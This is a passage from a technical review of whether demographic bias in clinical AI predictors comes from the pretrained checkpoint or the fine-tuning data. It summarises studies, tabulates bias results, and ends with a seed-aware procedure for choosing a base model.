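The regression adjusts for each altered version of the model separately, which removes any average difference between checkpoints. It therefore compares occupations within a checkpoint, but a team choosing a base model wants to know how the gap would change if it used a different one. The results are also less precise than they appear, because the 140 data points for the unaltered model come from only 28 occupations, each repeated for five templates.

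### Removing a group from the task data

If the task data explain most of the disparity, correcting the data should reduce it. Steed and colleagues first balanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she". This had almost no effect, and the disparities before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94.

Steed and colleagues then removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the Wikipedia training data. A model trained starting from random weights lost its earlier pattern of bias. Its disparities had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of the original pretrained model, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pretrained model kept its pattern, with a correlation of 0.93. Although its fine-tuning data included no comments containing "gay", it still treated harmless comments containing the word as suspicious. Steed and colleagues suspect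 that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult.

The low accuracy of the model with random weights can't fully explain this difference, because the same kind of model reproduced much of the pretrained model's pattern (0.64) when the training comments included the identity terms. A small number of mentions was enough for it to learn the bias.

It seems that the checkpoint and the task data could each produce much the same bias alone. This would explain why altering only the checkpoint changed so little, because the model could relearn the bias from the comments. It would also explain why cleaning only the comments failed. Removing one of two sufficient causes has no effect while the other remains, so the small effect of altering the checkpoint is weak evidence that the checkpoint is harmless.

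*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* repeated much of this work with BERT and found something similar for the biographies. The researchers deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she". This reduced the disparity for every occupation in the pretrained model and almost eliminated it in a model with random weights. The pretrained model's remaining bias may have come from subtler cues that it had learned to recognise only through pretraining.

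The paper contradicts itself about simpler corrections. According to its abstract, even slight changes in how often words occur together in the task data have a significant effect on a pretrained model. But in its experiments, which deserve more weight than the abstract, balancing pronouns did not help a pretrained model, and removing identity terms helped only a model without pretraining.

### Patients whom the records barely cover

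Hospitals may have very few patients from a group, though they seldom delete a group from their records. The scrubbing result suggests that a predictor's behaviour towards such patients could depend heavily on the checkpoint, because the labelled records contain little to override what it learned in pretraining. This is an inference from results on Wikipedia comments, and neither paper tested it on clinical data.

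A simple mathematical argument supports the idea that bias can survive fine-tuning. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) considered a linear model, in which each training example changes the weights in proportion to the model's error times the example's features. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight keeps the value it had in the checkpoint.

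The same reasoning extends to rare features. Suppose a predictor's score is s + w × g, where s measures the severity of the illness and g is 1 for patients from a small group and 0 for everyone else. The group should make no difference, so the correct value of w is 0, but the checkpoint starts it at 0.5. If the model minimises half the average squared error over all patients (the half only simplifies the algebra), each step multiplies w by 1 − ηf, where η is the step size and f is the group's share of the patients. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the results are:

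| Group's share of patients | w after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.45 |
| None | 0.50 |

In the idealized case, the same training run removes the bias against a large group and leaves nine-tenths of the bias against a very small one. Real networks use the same weights for many features, so training on other patients can also change how the model treats the small group, for better or worse.

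Whether fine-tuning corrects a bias depends on how often the records reveal a patient's group, as well as on how many patients belong to it. Few of the MIMIC-III discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied mentioned race. Fine-tuning on such notes would rarely correct an association with the word "Black", even at a hospital with many Black patients. The rarity of such mentions also limits the harm, because the association can affect predictions only for notes that contain the word or a proxy for it.

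### Whether a bias score predicts the disparity

A checkpoint can influence a predictor in ways the usual scores don't show. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this with static word vectors, an older technology that represents each word the same way in every sentence. Their intrinsic measure was WEAT, which tests whether, for example, male words are closer to career words and female words closer to family words.

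The team raised and lowered the bias in the vectors by altering either the training text or the finished vectors. They then built systems on the vectors and measured how the errors differed between groups. One system identified whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. If WEAT scores were good predictors of these differences, systems built on vectors with lower scores would have shown smaller ones.

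Across hundreds of models, there was no reliable relationship. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors but none with fastText vectors. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in recall was positive when the finished vectors were adjusted and negative when the training text was altered. For gender bias in Spanish, there was no positive correlation under any condition.

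An intrinsic test may be more informative when it matches the system's task. WEAT worked best for pronouns, where both the intrinsic test and the system's test involved occupations. An association between women and family words is less likely to predict how well a system detects abuse of women. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) revisited this comparison with both measures aligned to the same bias. It also describes another intrinsic measure, compression, that did correlate to some degree with disparities in language models. This suggests that a clinical audit should measure the association that could bias the predictions. A team building a sepsis predictor would learn little from how a checkpoint links women with nursing.

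Even a well-matched score may not show how much bias will transfer. Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias in image models by adding a yellow square to some of the training photographs of dogs. The original models were more sensitive to the square when more photographs contained it. After fine-tuning on other tasks, the models were still sensitive to the square, but their sensitivity had no clear relation to the number of photographs that had contained it. Work on debiasing language models is similarly inconclusive. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that lowering a checkpoint's gender bias often went with fairer results downstream, but it did not establish a direct relationship between the two measures.

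*Bias after Prompting* found much closer agreement, partly because it used the same measure before and after adaptation. The models had to identify which of two people, each described by occupation, a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". The pattern across 40 occupations was nearly the same whether they used the model's next-word predictions or its answers to multiple-choice questions.

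This agreement is less informative than it looks because the researchers measured the same weights twice, and they make no causal claim. The size of the bias can also change while its pattern stays similar. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked the question directly, although the correlation was still 0.94. In a question-answering task, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and socioeconomic status, but as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

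The same paper compared two checkpoints before and after instruction tuning, which does change the weights. The patterns of gender bias before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. So occupational bias can survive instruction tuning largely intact. But instruction data cover thousands of topics and may contain little about which jobs men and women do. A hospital's labels relate directly to the decision in which a disparity would appear, so training on them should be able to change it more.

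### Crossing checkpoints with training data

The clearest way to compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to fine-tune several checkpoints on each of several datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* did this with two checkpoints, T5-11B and OLMo-7B, and the two instruction datasets originally used to tune them. The researchers fine-tuned every combination with three random seeds and scored each model on 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a model might choose a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over an equivalent one with a "10% mortality rate".

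Each model had a profile of 32 scores. On average, the profiles of models with the same checkpoint were 11% closer together than those of models with different checkpoints, while sharing instruction data made profiles only 4% closer. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and so might strengthen the checkpoint's influence, but they saw the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

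For these biases, the checkpoint mattered more than the tuning data, as the strong hypothesis predicts. This result is a poor guide to clinical disparities, though, because most of the 32 biases have nothing to do with demographic groups, and the instruction datasets did not target them. The two main checkpoints also differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data. Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much higher with another.

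An experiment with photographs comes closer to a swap test for demographic bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one model to tell men from women in celebrity photographs, and three comparison models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on the same 1,024 photographs to recognise another attribute, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, and measured the difference in false-positive rates between women and men.

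They repeated this for 11 attributes. For four of them, the checkpoint trained on gender led to a larger gap than any comparison checkpoint did. The weak hypothesis is therefore true of some tasks but not others, even when the checkpoint has learned only to tell men from women.

### Two clinical comparisons

There is less clinical evidence. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, an open Google model, to find mentions of housing, transport, employment and other social circumstances in the notes of cancer patients. To test for bias, they used GPT-4 to add a race or ethnicity and a gender to synthetic sentences. These additions changed the fine-tuned model's answer for 14.3% of sentences, compared with 21.5% for ChatGPT. When the task was to find only adverse circumstances, such as unemployment,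 the rates were 9.9% and 18.2%.

In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) found such an advantage on only one of two tasks. They first trained models to recognise why people with HIV might miss their medication, using sentences from chatbot conversations and interviews. They then added descriptions such as "Asian woman" or "Latino trans person" to 837 sentences from other sources. The fine-tuned Flan-T5 changed its answer for 19.35% of these sentences and GPT-4.1 for 18.04%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the second task, rating the risk of missed doses, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 changed 17.80% of its answers and a prompted Gemma 3 12B changed 22.22%. The abstract's claim that the fine-tuned models were more robust to demographic descriptions is therefore true only of the second task.

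The models also made different errors on the first task, although their rates were similar. When Flan-T5 changed its answer, it usually switched to "social situation" (65% of changes), a category that includes stigma. GPT-4.1 most often switched to "none" (44%), which would hide the patient's problem from staff.

Neither study is a swap test, because the fine-tuned and prompted models in each differed in size, architecture, pretraining data and method of adaptation. Any of these could explain a difference in bias. If Flan-T5 is steadier than ChatGPT, fine-tuning may be the reason, or it may have been steadier from the start. The audit of triage for children avoids this problem by comparing Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning, but it did so for only one checkpoint.

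Neither study included a neutral edit, so some of the changes may have come simply from adding words. A model could also change its answers equally often for every group, so changed answers do not necessarily mean a disparity in errors.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless had most of the materials for a swap test. They fine-tuned several general and medical checkpoints on the same labelled sentences, but tested only the most accurate ones with demographic descriptions. Flan-T5-large and Clinical-T5-large would make a particularly good pair, because they have the same architecture and size and the team trained both with LoRA. Running the 837 altered sentences through both models would show how much the choice of checkpoint affects these shifts. The comparison would need care, because Clinical-T5-large was clearly less accurate at recognising barriers.

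### When transfer is likely

Wang and Russakovsky found that the number of labelled examples was one of the main factors that distinguished tasks that inherited bias from those that did not. For earrings, the gender-trained checkpoint and the comparison checkpoint gave similar gaps after fine-tuning on about 512 photographs. For bags under the eyes, this required about 4,096. These numbers won't carry over to language models and hospital notes, but they show that the amount of data needed can vary eightfold between two tasks that use the same photographs.

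Bias was also more likely to transfer when gender predicted the label in the task data, because fine-tuning does not penalize associations that improve accuracy. The same could happen in a hospital where a disease is more common in one group, or where clinicians diagnose it more often in that group.

A third factor was how easy gender was to recognise compared with the attribute itself. Glasses are easy to see, so a model can learn to detect them directly. A slightly open mouth is harder to detect, so the model is more likely to rely on gender cues it has already learned. By analogy, transfer should be a greater risk when a note states the patient's sex in its first line but the signs of the illness are subtle and scattered. None of the studies described here has established this for clinical text.

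How much bias survives also depends on which layers are fine-tuned. Salman and colleagues found that their yellow square had more influence when they updated only the last layer than when they updated the whole network. They then added squares at random to the task data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Full fine-tuning removed the bias, but training only the last layer did not remove it completely. A predictor built on frozen vectors, like the classifiers in *Hurtful Words*, is therefore more exposed to the checkpoint's bias than a fully fine-tuned one like NYUTron.

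Full fine-tuning does not protect against a bias that nothing in the task data contradicts. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a model on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned the whole network on photographs of dogs and cats without people. When they tested it on photographs that included people, the presence of people still affected its predictions.

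By contrast, modest changes to the task data can sometimes overwrite what the checkpoint learned. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's tests, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the training data, and the false-positive rates of men and women differed by 46 points. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the difference to 27 points and left the AUROC at 0.88. Raising it to 40% reduced the difference to 5 points but lowered the AUROC to 0.85. Steed and colleagues had no such success when they balanced biographies. They point out that balancing pronouns does not change the context in which words appear, so the model could still learn the same associations from the remaining text.

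A large clinical dataset can still contain few examples of the outcome in a small patient group. If a hospital has 100,000 labelled records, 1% of them from patients in a particular group, and the outcome occurs in 2% of cases, only about 20 records come from patients in that group who had the outcome. Fine-tuning may overwrite the checkpoint's associations for most patients but leave them largely in place for this group. A swap test that reports only the average gap, or only the gap between men and women, could therefore miss the patients for whom the choice of checkpoint matters most.

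## Choosing a base model

A low bias score is weak evidence that a checkpoint will make a fair predictor, because fine-tuning removes some associations and the usual scores miss others. The scores are more useful as warnings. If a checkpoint rates patients who need an interpreter as less urgent, for example, the team knows to test its predictions for those patients after fine-tuning. The final choice should depend on how the candidates behave once they have been fine-tuned on the hospital's own records.

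That takes time and computing power, but choosing the medical model, the larger model or the one with the best published bias score is not a reliable substitute.

### Medical models

In *CLIMB*, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on all three shortcuts. They measured how strongly models link diagnoses with names. They also asked each model for the diagnoses in 199 hospital records of white men, then changed the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance and measured the change in recall, the share of true diagnoses that the model found. In the table, a lower AssocMAD means more even associations with names. The recall figures are calculated from the changes, which the paper gives both in points and as percentages.

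| Model | Type | AssocMAD | Recall on the original records | Change when the man becomes a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | General | 0.29 | 23% | −3.53 points |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical, from Mistral v0.1 | 0.32 | 20% | −4.30 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 46.7B | General | 0.54 | 35% | −0.38 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | General | 0.20 | 34% | −2.74 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | General | 0.77 | 26% | −0.36 |
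| Meditron 7B | Medical, from Llama 2 | 0.20 | 1% | +0.54 |
| Asclepius 7B | Medical, from Llama 2 | 0.67 | 3% | −2.14 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | General | 0.97 | 28% | −0.59 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | General | 0.45 | 31% | −0.32 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | General | 0.36 | 34% | −1.05 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical, from Llama 3 | 0.55 | 5% | −4.90 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | General | 0.49 | 47% | +0.39 |

Changing the patient's sex affected all four medical models more than it affected the general models that Zhang and colleagues compared them with. But none of the changes in recall was statistically significant, and some look more like malfunctions than bias. OpenBioLLM, for example, lost nearly all its recall whether the patient was changed to a woman or to a Black, Hispanic or Asian person. The evidence is clearer that three of the four medical models could barely do the task with prompting alone.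 Fine-tuning might restore that ability, so poor recall here doesn't rule them out as base models.

Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, compared medical models with other types in 15 languages. One of their fairness tests asked 13 models to fill in a blank in a sentence such as "___ is the chief neurosurgeon", and counted gender-neutral answers such as "they". Another asked questions such as whether a rich or a poor patient should get the last ventilator, and counted refusals to choose. These are the averages for each type of model, with languages grouped by how much text is available in them:

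| Type (number of models) | Neutral answers: high-resource | Mid | Low | Refusals: high-resource | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (3) | 51% | 71% | 36% | 61% | 61% | 56% |
| Large open (4) | 36% | 38% | 19% | 48% | 51% | 40% |
| Small open (3) | 36% | 42% | 27% | 43% | 45% | 39% |
| Medical (3) | 31% | 25% | 21% | 36% | 35% | 26% |

As a group, the medical models did worst in every column but one, though some individual general models did worse. For example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama gave neutral answers only 14% of the time in the mid-resource languages, compared with 23% to 27% for the medical models. In a third test, where models filled in a missing nationality, the medical models' answers were the most skewed towards particular nationalities, especially in low-resource languages.

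These tests are more useful for judging a chatbot than for choosing a base model. A predictor that must output a triage level can't answer "they" or refuse to choose, so fine-tuning may make both habits irrelevant. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) adds that a high rate of neutral answers may hide disparities, because a model can learn to avoid a question without losing the underlying association. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the medical models had too little safety tuning, or that medical training undid some of it. They did not compare the medical models with the base models they were built from, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

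Medical models also differ greatly from each other, as MedLLaMA2-7B and the MedGemma models did in the triage audit. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that the level of stereotyping varied with the medical dataset used for training.

*Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) reports opposite tendencies in two medical models. Palmyra-Med recommended medication for chronic cancer pain more often for Hispanic women than for four other groups, while Meditron 70B recommended painkillers less often for Hispanic women in three other kinds of case. This evidence is weak because eight models, five kinds of pain and 28 pairs of groups make 1,120 comparisons, of which about 56 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Tests of triage judgements and specialist referrals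 showed no significant differences.

### Evidence from chest X-rays

The most direct comparison of medical and general pretraining comes from images, not language. Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, took three models pretrained on ordinary photographs and three pretrained on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned all six on the same 76,205 X-rays to recognise 14 findings. They then averaged the results over the findings, using test sets with equal disease rates in every group. When they combined the models of each kind, the results were:

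| Pretraining images | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 80.4 | 0.78 points | 2.94 points |
| Medical images | 81.6 | 1.39 points | 3.12 points |

Medical pretraining gave better accuracy but larger gaps. The racial gap differed by only 0.18 points, and the combined results have no intervals, so the evidence for sex is stronger. Khan and colleagues suspect that the larger gaps come from the make-up of the medical images. In CheXpert, one of the X-ray collections they used, 78% of the patients with a recorded race were white, 15% Asian and 7% Black.

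Balancing the fine-tuning data by race reduced the disparities, but in most comparisons medical pretraining remained at a disadvantage, which suggests that some of the bias came from the checkpoints. Adding a second X-ray collection to CheXpert for pretraining reduced one model's gap by sex from 1.49 to 1.29 points and slightly raised its accuracy. Medical pretraining is therefore not necessarily harmful in itself, even for images.

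### Larger models

Model size does not reliably predict bias either. In *CLIMB*, the 13B version of Llama 2 had a worse AssocMAD score than the 7B version, but the 70B version had the best score of the three. The largest Mistral and Llama 3 models had worse AssocMAD scores than their smaller versions, but changing the patient's sex affected the largest models' recall less.

*HALF* (2025) covers several kinds of task. Of the Llama models it tested, the 3B model had the lowest bias on all three measures used for summaries, lower than both the 1B and 8B models.

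Outside medicine, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 models with 12 million to 400 million parameters (a range that includes NYUTron) to detect toxic comments. They measured violations of equalized odds as the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. Larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but size accounted for only about 13% and 4% of the variation on the two datasets (correlations of −0.36 and −0.19).

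### Published bias scores

A base model chosen by its bias score alone may perform poorly. Meditron tied for the best AssocMAD in *CLIMB* but found only about 1% of the diagnoses. A model that finds almost nothing has little room to do worse for one group than another. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes the same problem in models that write X-ray reports, several of which had small gaps between groups mainly because they were weak for everyone.

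AssocMAD scores also did not show which models' recall changed most with a patient's sex. Llama 2 Chat 13B had the worst score, but its recall changed by only 0.59 points. Mistral Instruct v0.2 tied with Meditron for the best score, but its recall fell by 2.74 points.

Another benchmark might put the same models in a different order. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked a set of models with several widely used methods and got disparate rankings. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten leading models. The models followed male stereotypes when they wrote text or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, but favoured women when they chose between people. Both results may be right, because the tests measure different behaviour, so a hospital needs a test of the behaviour that could harm its patients.

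A general test that was more realistic than word probabilities, but easier to run than a full clinical trial of each model, would be useful. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) tried asking models whether one sentence followed from another, and found this no better than word probabilities for measuring bias.

### What developers disclose about training data

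Model documentation usually describes the sources and amount of training text but not how the text portrays different groups. The documentation for MMed-Llama 3 reports 25.5 billion tokens of medical text in six languages, and Meditron's documentation lists PubMed articles and medical guidelines. Asclepius was trained on questions and answers that a language model generated from published case reports. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Asclepius improved only slightly on Llama 2's AssocMAD because case reports often mention a patient's demographic details alongside the diagnosis.

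A medical model's documentation may cover only its last stage of training. Meditron, for example, was trained on PubMed, but it was built on Llama 2, which had already learned from web text that Meta has not released. Open corpora are much more informative because a team can search them for the diseases and groups it cares about. Maslenkova and colleagues released the HC4 corpus for this kind of work.

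Even a full count of patients by race and sex would not predict a model's associations, because wording and model architecture also affect them. Documentation is most useful for identifying the parent model, so that the team can test both models. It may also show whether the test data were used in pretraining. A checkpoint pretrained on MIMIC-III notes could have an unfair advantage in a comparison that uses the same patients.

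### Why one run of each model is not enough

Fine-tuning the same checkpoint on the same data with different random seeds can produce different predictors, because the seed determines choices such as the order of the training examples.

In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained ClinicalBERT classifiers on MIMIC-III to predict either death in hospital or one of 25 conditions. They tested 1,000 pairs of random seeds, with one seed in each pair setting the order of the examples and the other setting the classifier's starting weights. Among the runs whose validation AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, disparities between groups still varied widely.

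Much of this variation arises because some groups are small. The test data for predicting death in hospital included 1,860 white patients but only 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian patients. If five of the Asian patients died, a seed that made the model miss one more death would lower its true-positive rate for that group by 20 points. When Amir and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, the results for white patients and for men varied about as much as those for minorities.

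A team can't solve the problem by picking the fairest seed. In most tasks, a seed's disparities on the validation data had little or no correlation with those on the test data. Choosing seeds for both accuracy and fairness gave no statistically significant improvement.

Baldini and colleagues found similar variation in classifying toxic comments. Across seeds, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalized-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In their main comparison of 14 models on the same dataset, the gaps of the fairest and least fair models differed by only 0.15. The seed alone could therefore have moved a model from near the top of the fairness ranking to near the bottom.

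*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with different random seeds and levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. Larger and more varied training data reduced the effect of the seed, but training for more rounds on the same data did not.

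Ginjala and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2.77σ for the difference between two single runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across seeds. Changing the seed alone would usually produce a smaller difference. The factor is 1.96 × √2, with the √2 included because both runs vary. Averaging over seeds lowers the threshold. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, three seeds were enough for the average scores to correlate strongly with those of the original fully fine-tuned model.

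### A selection procedure

1. **State the harm and the groups.** For a readmission predictor, the main harm might be missing patients who will soon return. The team should name the groups it will compare, including combinations such as older Black women, and choose the error rate that captures the harm.
2. **List the candidates and what their developers disclose.** The list should include a general model, and the parent of any medical model.
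3. **Screen the candidates with paired cases.** The test needs repeated runs, a neutral edit, and added symptoms that ought to change the answer. Because screening predicts the final disparity poorly, the team should drop only clear failures, such as a model that hardly responds to severe illness. For a checkpoint that can't yet attempt the task, template tests can provide warnings but not grounds for rejection.
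4. **Fine-tune the finalists on the same pilot data, with at least five seeds each.** "The same procedure" should mean the same effort to find good settings, not identical settings. In Baldini and colleagues' experiments, large models broke down at a learning rate that suited smaller ones.
5. **Compare accuracy, error rates in each group, gaps and intervals.** The team should do this on patients it did not use to choose the settings.
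6. **Apply a rule fixed in advance.** Otherwise, with several groups and measures, the team could find a reason to prefer almost any model.

One possible rule first rejects any model that finds fewer than 75% of true cases in any group. Among the rest, it selects the model with the smaller gap between groups if the 95% interval for the difference between the models' gaps excludes zero. Otherwise, it selects the more accurate model, or the cheaper one if accuracy doesn't clearly differ either.

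Suppose two finalists pass the first test. Over five seeds, model A has a mean gap of 6 points and model B a mean gap of 4, each with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the difference is:

√(3²/5 + 3²/5) = √3.6 ≈ 1.9 points

The difference of 2 points is barely larger than its standard error. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors each way, from −2.4 to +6.4 points. The data don't show which model has the smaller gap, so the next step under the rule is to compare accuracy. The models may still differ in fairness, since B's true gap could be 6 points smaller than A's or 2 points larger.

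With only one run of each model, the two gaps would have to differ by more than 8.3 points to pass the threshold from Ginjala and colleagues. If B's gap is 2 points smaller on average, a comparison of single runs would favour A about a third of the time. With five seeds each, that falls to about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the team would need about 36 seeds for each model. Five seeds give the same chance only for differences of about 6 points or more.

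These intervals cover variation between training runs, but not the variation that would come from testing on different patients. If all the runs use the same test patients, adding seeds does not reduce this second source of error. The team can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the test patients and recalculating the difference between the models. Ginjala and colleagues found that nearly quadrupling one test set made its sampling interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds.

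### Cost and small groups

At NYUTron's rate, fine-tuning three finalists with five seeds each would take 720 processor-hours, compared with about 12,000 for NYUTron's pretraining. Larger models need more compute, but LoRA or a smaller pilot dataset can reduce the amount. But on the larger of Baldini and colleagues' two datasets, fairness generally kept improving with more fine-tuning data even after accuracy had levelled off, so the fairness gaps measured in a pilot with too little data could differ from those in the final predictor.

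Labelled patient records are harder to obtain than computing time. To measure a true-positive rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs roughly 61 true cases in the group. If the group makes up 1% of patients and 2% of the group has the outcome, the team needs about 300,000 records to find that many cases. Hospitals can pool several years of data or work with other hospitals, but many comparisons will still have too few cases.

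Merging small groups into larger ones makes the numbers look better but can hide the problem. In a study of deaths in intensive care, *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) found that separate summaries by ethnicity, gender and insurance hid different results for combinations of the three, including some of the larger ones. The team should report how many true cases each estimate is based on, and treat a group with too few as untested. Paired cases can still provide some evidence about such a group because they don't require real patients from it.

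### Choosing between accuracy and equality

The most accurate model may not have the smallest performance gap between groups, so the team should also compare how well each model performs for the worst-off group. In Khan and colleagues' X-ray results, all the models did worse for women. If the overall AUROC is close to the average for men and women, the models pretrained on medical images scored about 80.9 for women and those pretrained on photographs about 80.0. The medical models had a larger gap but were probably more accurate for both sexes, so choosing the smaller gap would probably have given women a less accurate model.

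A larger gap in accuracy between groups can do harm even if accuracy falls for no group, when the predictor is used to allocate something scarce, such as intensive care beds. If a model became better at recognising severe illness in men but not in women, beds could go to men that would otherwise have gone to women. In that case, a hospital might reasonably accept lower accuracy for a smaller gap. When a predictor only prompts an extra blood test and there are enough tests for everyone, the accuracy in each group usually matters more than the gap.

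Overall accuracy and accuracy within groups may often not conflict. Amir and colleagues found no evidence of a trade-off between them, and their most accurate runs tended to have smaller gaps between groups. If every candidate fails the minimum standard for some group, the rule should allow the team to reject them all.

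## Changing the checkpoint before fine-tuning

If every candidate carries a worrying association, a team can try to remove it from a checkpoint before fine-tuning.

A good test of this idea would fine-tune the original and altered checkpoints on the same records and compare the gaps between patient groups. It would also include a third checkpoint that received the same extra training without debiasing, because extra training alone can change a gap. In medicine, the closest test is still the attempt in *Hurtful Words* to hide gender from a model, which had mixed results. The other studies either are outside medicine or don't measure gaps between patient groups.

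### Four kinds of alteration

The most direct approach is continued pretraining on balanced text. A team adds copies of its documents with "he" and "she" swapped, then trains the checkpoint on both versions. If the originals link hypertension with men, the copies link it equally with women. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) points out that this takes more computation than editing the model's vectors because the model has to be retrained. Swapping can also produce nonsense, such as a man who is 30 weeks pregnant. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) instead change the training objective so that BERT is optimized for the worst case rather than the average. They report less bias across several demographic attributes with little loss of performance.

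Projection methods remove a direction from the model's vectors. SentenceDebias, the method that Steed and colleagues tested under the name SentDebias, compares vectors for sentences that differ only in a group word and finds the main direction in which they differ. If v is that direction, with length 1, each vector h becomes:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Suppose a patient's vector is (3, 4) and the race direction is (1, 0). The formula turns the vector into (0, 4). If the model computes severity along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the patient's severity score falls from 5 to 3.2, although the team meant to remove only race. A related method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a simple classifier to detect the bias, removes the direction the classifier used, then repeats both steps.

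Unlearning trains the model to make stereotyped answers less likely. It reverses ordinary training, which makes the answers in the training data more likely.

A team can also fine-tune the model on another task, with a penalty for bias, before fine-tuning it on the target task.

### Debiasing on one task, fine-tuning on another

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* was an early test of the preliminary round. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while penalising bias, discarded its output layer, and fine-tuned the rest on another task without the penalty. For hate speech, they removed each group word, such as "Muslim", from a post, measured how much the prediction changed, and penalised the square of that change. For some other tasks, they used a second network to hide a sensitive attribute, much as *Hurtful Words* did with gender.

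The experiments used six datasets, covering hate speech, toxic posts, occupations and pronouns. The measure of bias in hate speech detection compares the false-positive rate for sentences containing each of 25 words that name groups of people with the overall rate. The table shows the sum of those differences, so a lower number means less bias. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

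| Preliminary data → final data | No preliminary round | Ordinary preliminary round | Debiased preliminary round | Debiasing during the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Debiasing accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement when both rounds used posts from the same source. When the sources differed, an ordinary preliminary round without debiasing achieved 70% to 77% of the improvement. The remaining differences (14.0 against 12.2, and 8.3 against 6.9) are small compared with the variation between runs. Without the ordinary round as a control, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole improvement to debiasing.

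The preliminary round increased pronoun bias, even with debiasing. The gap in performance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences was 8.0 points with no preliminary round, 10.5 after ordinary training on biographies, and 9.3 after debiased training on them. Debiasing removed about half of the increase.

The best result was for tweets in African American English, which toxicity detectors often wrongly flag. A debiased preliminary round raised the share of presumably harmless tweets that the detector did not flag from 78.8% to 81.2%, while debiasing during the final task lowered that share. But in another experiment, an ordinary preliminary round on two datasets reached 81.1%, so this gain may not have required debiasing either.

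Correcting several biases at once was less reliable. One combination reduced neither the hate speech bias nor the false alarms on ordinary news sentences, and another produced useless pronoun models in five of six runs. Freezing the debiased weights before the final task to preserve the correction increased bias in two of three experiments and reduced accuracy in all three.

If a hospital debiased a readmission model and then fine-tuned it to predict sepsis, the debiasing would have to carry over to different data and a different task, which is the weaker kind of transfer. Based on the results, there is little reason to expect the sepsis model to be much less biased.

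### Racial and LGBTQ+ associations in medical language

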